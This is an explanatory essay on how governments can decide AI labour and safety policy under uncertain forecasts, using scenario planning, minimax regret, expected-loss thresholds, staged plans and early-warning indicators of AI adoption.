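Even the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year difference could be the time needed for adoption, but Sarma and colleagues attribute much of it to framing. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

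Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out a response to each. A government can use this method to decide what to think about, but not how much to spend.

### Choosing a plan

RAND researchers developed robust decision-making for problems such as long-term water supply. Analysts use it to find a plan that works acceptably under many sets of assumptions, rather than the best plan under one set. They test a proposed plan in a model with hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs and look for the combinations in which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again.

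Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, ties its measures to the level of unemployment. At 10 percent, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance, with extra support for the worst-hit industries. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments might need a basic income or public ownership of shares, though Anthropic is less certain about this.

A plan that takes effect only when unemployment rises would work as intended in the standard extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. But in the version where wages adjust at once, unemployment is 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, while cognitive workers' wages are 42 percent lower, and the plan would do nothing for them. Without judging which version is more likely, a government could fix this by also responding to falling wages, for example with insurance that replaces part of the pay people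 lose when they change jobs.

A government choosing between two plans can also compare how much it might regret each one, using the minimax regret rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A plan's regret in a given scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan in that scenario. Under the rule, the government chooses the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

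Suppose a government can either wait or prepare by expanding its unemployment insurance and training more staff to run it. The losses in this example are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

| | Loss if change is modest | Loss if change is extreme | Largest regret | Expected loss at a 2.5% chance of extreme change | Expected loss at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 180 | 7.5 | 75 |
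| Prepare | 10 | 120 | 10 | 12.75 | 37.5 |

If change is modest, waiting is the best plan, and a government that prepared has a regret of 10, the amount it spent. If change is extreme, preparing is best, and a government that waited has a regret of 300 − 120 = 180. Under the rule, the government should therefore prepare.

Expected loss gives the same answer only if extreme change is likely enough. Preparing has the lower expected loss if:

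chance of extreme change > cost ÷ (cost + benefit)

The spending wastes 10 if change is modest and saves 180 if it is extreme, so it is worthwhile on average when the chance of extreme change is above 10/190, or about 5 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 6 and 60 percent can therefore approve the same budget despite disagreeing about AI.

After months of debate, superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.5 percent to economic growth above 15 percent in some year this century, while AI experts gave 25 percent. At those odds, the superforecaster would wait and the AI expert would prepare, and neither would be making a mistake given their beliefs.

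Minimax regret seems to avoid the disagreement only because it ignores probabilities. It would favour preparing even if the chance of extreme change were one in a million. The result also depends on which plans are being compared. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that loses 60 if change is modest and 40 if it is extreme. The largest regret from preparing is now 80, because the crash programme would lose 80 less in the extreme scenario. The crash programme's largest regret is 60, so the rule now favours it. Yet the crash programme has a lower expected loss than preparing only if the chance of extreme change is above 38 percent, which is higher than either official in the table believes.

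The calculation also assumes that preparation works. If preparation reduced the loss from extreme change only from 300 to 290, the chance of extreme change would have to be above 50 percent to justify it. Whether a job-placement office can help accountants become electricians may then matter more to the decision than any forecast of AI.

A staged plan can bring the two officials closer to agreement. Suppose the government spends 2 on better data and a draft law, and prepares fully only if warning signs appear. Extreme change then costs 130 in total if the warning comes in time and 300 if it comes too late. With an 80 percent chance of a timely warning and no false alarms, the expected loss is about 6 for the official who puts the chance of extreme change at 2.5 percent, and that official should prefer this plan to waiting. For the official who puts it at 25 percent, the expected loss is 42.5,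 so preparing at once is still better. The first official should choose the staged plan if the chance of a timely warning is at least 46 percent, while the second would need it to be 92 percent.

### How much evidence should come before rules

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts writes for governments, calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may establish rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's first edition came out in January 2025 and, as Sarma and colleagues note, needed two updates before the end of that year to keep up with developments.

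There are good practical reasons to wait for evidence before making rules. A law written for chatbots may not fit AI systems that act on their own, and parliaments are slow to repeal laws. Large companies can also afford lawyers and paperwork that would put a small competitor out of business. Cochrane's objection to the economists' statement of July 2026 is part of the same argument.

Others answer that waiting for evidence is also a choice with consequences. While a government waits, companies build data centres and reorganise their staff around AI, which makes some later rules much more expensive. For some harms, conclusive evidence would also come too late to prevent them. For example, nobody could prove conclusively that AI causes mass unemployment until it had already done so.

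Companies also hold much of the missing evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI to be the most relevant early sign of a sudden acceleration. But a company that measures this share may not want to publish the figure, because competitors and regulators would see it. If a government declined to act for lack of evidence, companies would have an even stronger reason to withhold it.

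Rules that require companies to report such figures, or to disclose serious accidents, therefore suit both sides better than most measures. They cost little, a parliament can repeal them, and they produce the evidence that sceptics ask for. The choice is much harder for expensive measures that are difficult to undo, such as restricting who may develop powerful AI. If such a restriction saved the same 180 in the extreme scenario but cost 60 in the modest one, it would make sense only if the chance of extreme change were above 25 percent.

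Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy advice on resilience. They want society to get better at limiting harm and recovering from it, rather than try to prevent every dangerous use. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for the people who defend computer systems. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, so they do well in both columns of the table.

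Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because they think society would be more fragile if it depended on those few never failing. A person who expects superintelligent machines soon may think it reckless to let many companies build them. People with these two views would choose opposite policies, and no choice is safe under both, so it isn't always possible to find a policy that everyone accepts.

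Resilience also requires that people survive the first failure and have time to learn from it. That assumption seems reasonable for most fraud, hacking and job losses. Resilience offers much less protection against a single catastrophe that people can't recover from, so the case for relying on it alone still depends partly on judging such events unlikely.

### Early warnings

A staged plan is only as good as its warning signs. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists suggest that the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. The S-curves in the model by Korinek and colleagues show why it would take that long. They imply these shares of all work done with AI:

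| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027 the three paths differ by about one percentage point, which is probably less than the error in the starting figure of 1.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues got that figure by multiplying the 14 percent of work for which people already use Claude to a significant extent by a rough guess that AI does a tenth of the cases. By the start of 2028 the difference should be visible, particularly to someone who repeats the same survey and tracks the change in the share instead of its level. By then the share has risen 1.6-fold from mid-2026 on the modest path and more than fivefold on the extreme one.

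In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose a much longer list of indicators, from the electricity AI systems use to countries' export prices. They don't expect a specific value of any indicator to mark the arrival of transformative AI. Some indicators are also hard to interpret. For example, AI raises interest rates in some economic models and lowers them in others. The indicators below seem the most useful for early warning because each is closely related to a point on which forecasters disagree.

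| Indicator | Sign of rapid change | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects that AI completes alone | Projects that take a person several weeks | Firms may not use the ability |
| Share of AI research that AI performs | More than half | Companies measure it themselves |
| Share of all work done with AI | A fivefold rise by early 2028 | Surveys often count users, not tasks |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | A rise towards 90% | The best records cover one company's customers |
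| Time a displaced office worker needs to find a job in a new occupation | Well above the usual three months | A recession has the same effect |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with other jobs | A steady fall | A shortage of builders has the same effect |

The first two signs come from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest that planners should stop assuming progress will be slow if either one appears. For the fourth sign, about half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like delegation, as does about three quarters of its use through other companies' software. Weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI could be another early sign, but researchers still disagree about its cause. GDP, unemployment and labour's share of income mostly confirm changes that have already happened.

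Several imperfect indicators are better than one, provided they can fail for different reasons. For example, if office workers take longer to find jobs but builders don't, a general recession is a less likely explanation. If a company reports that AI does most of its research, outsiders can check whether its systems also improve faster on tests the company has never seen.

Warning signs can lead people to the same decision even when their forecasts don't converge. Suppose the two officials agree beforehand that a fivefold rise in AI use by 2028 is three times as likely if extreme change is coming as if it isn't. If the rise happens, then by Bayes' rule the official who put the chance of extreme change at 2.5 percent should raise it to about 7 percent, and the one who put it at 25 percent should raise it to 50 percent. Their forecasts are further apart than before, but both would now prepare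 because both are above the 5 percent threshold at which preparing is worthwhile. They need to agree beforehand because, once the figures are out, each can find a reason to interpret them differently.

Waiting for evidence is still a problem for policies that take a long time to set up. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, since a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it, while policies for workers can wait for changes in the labour market. But suppose a government needs two years to pass a law, hire staff and rebuild the computer systems that pay out benefits. If it starts when the adoption figures diverge in early 2028, it will finish in early 2030, when nearly one in five cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is already unemployed. It could start on the computer systems now, since they are slow to replace and useful in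 any recession, and set the level of benefits once it has the adoption figures.
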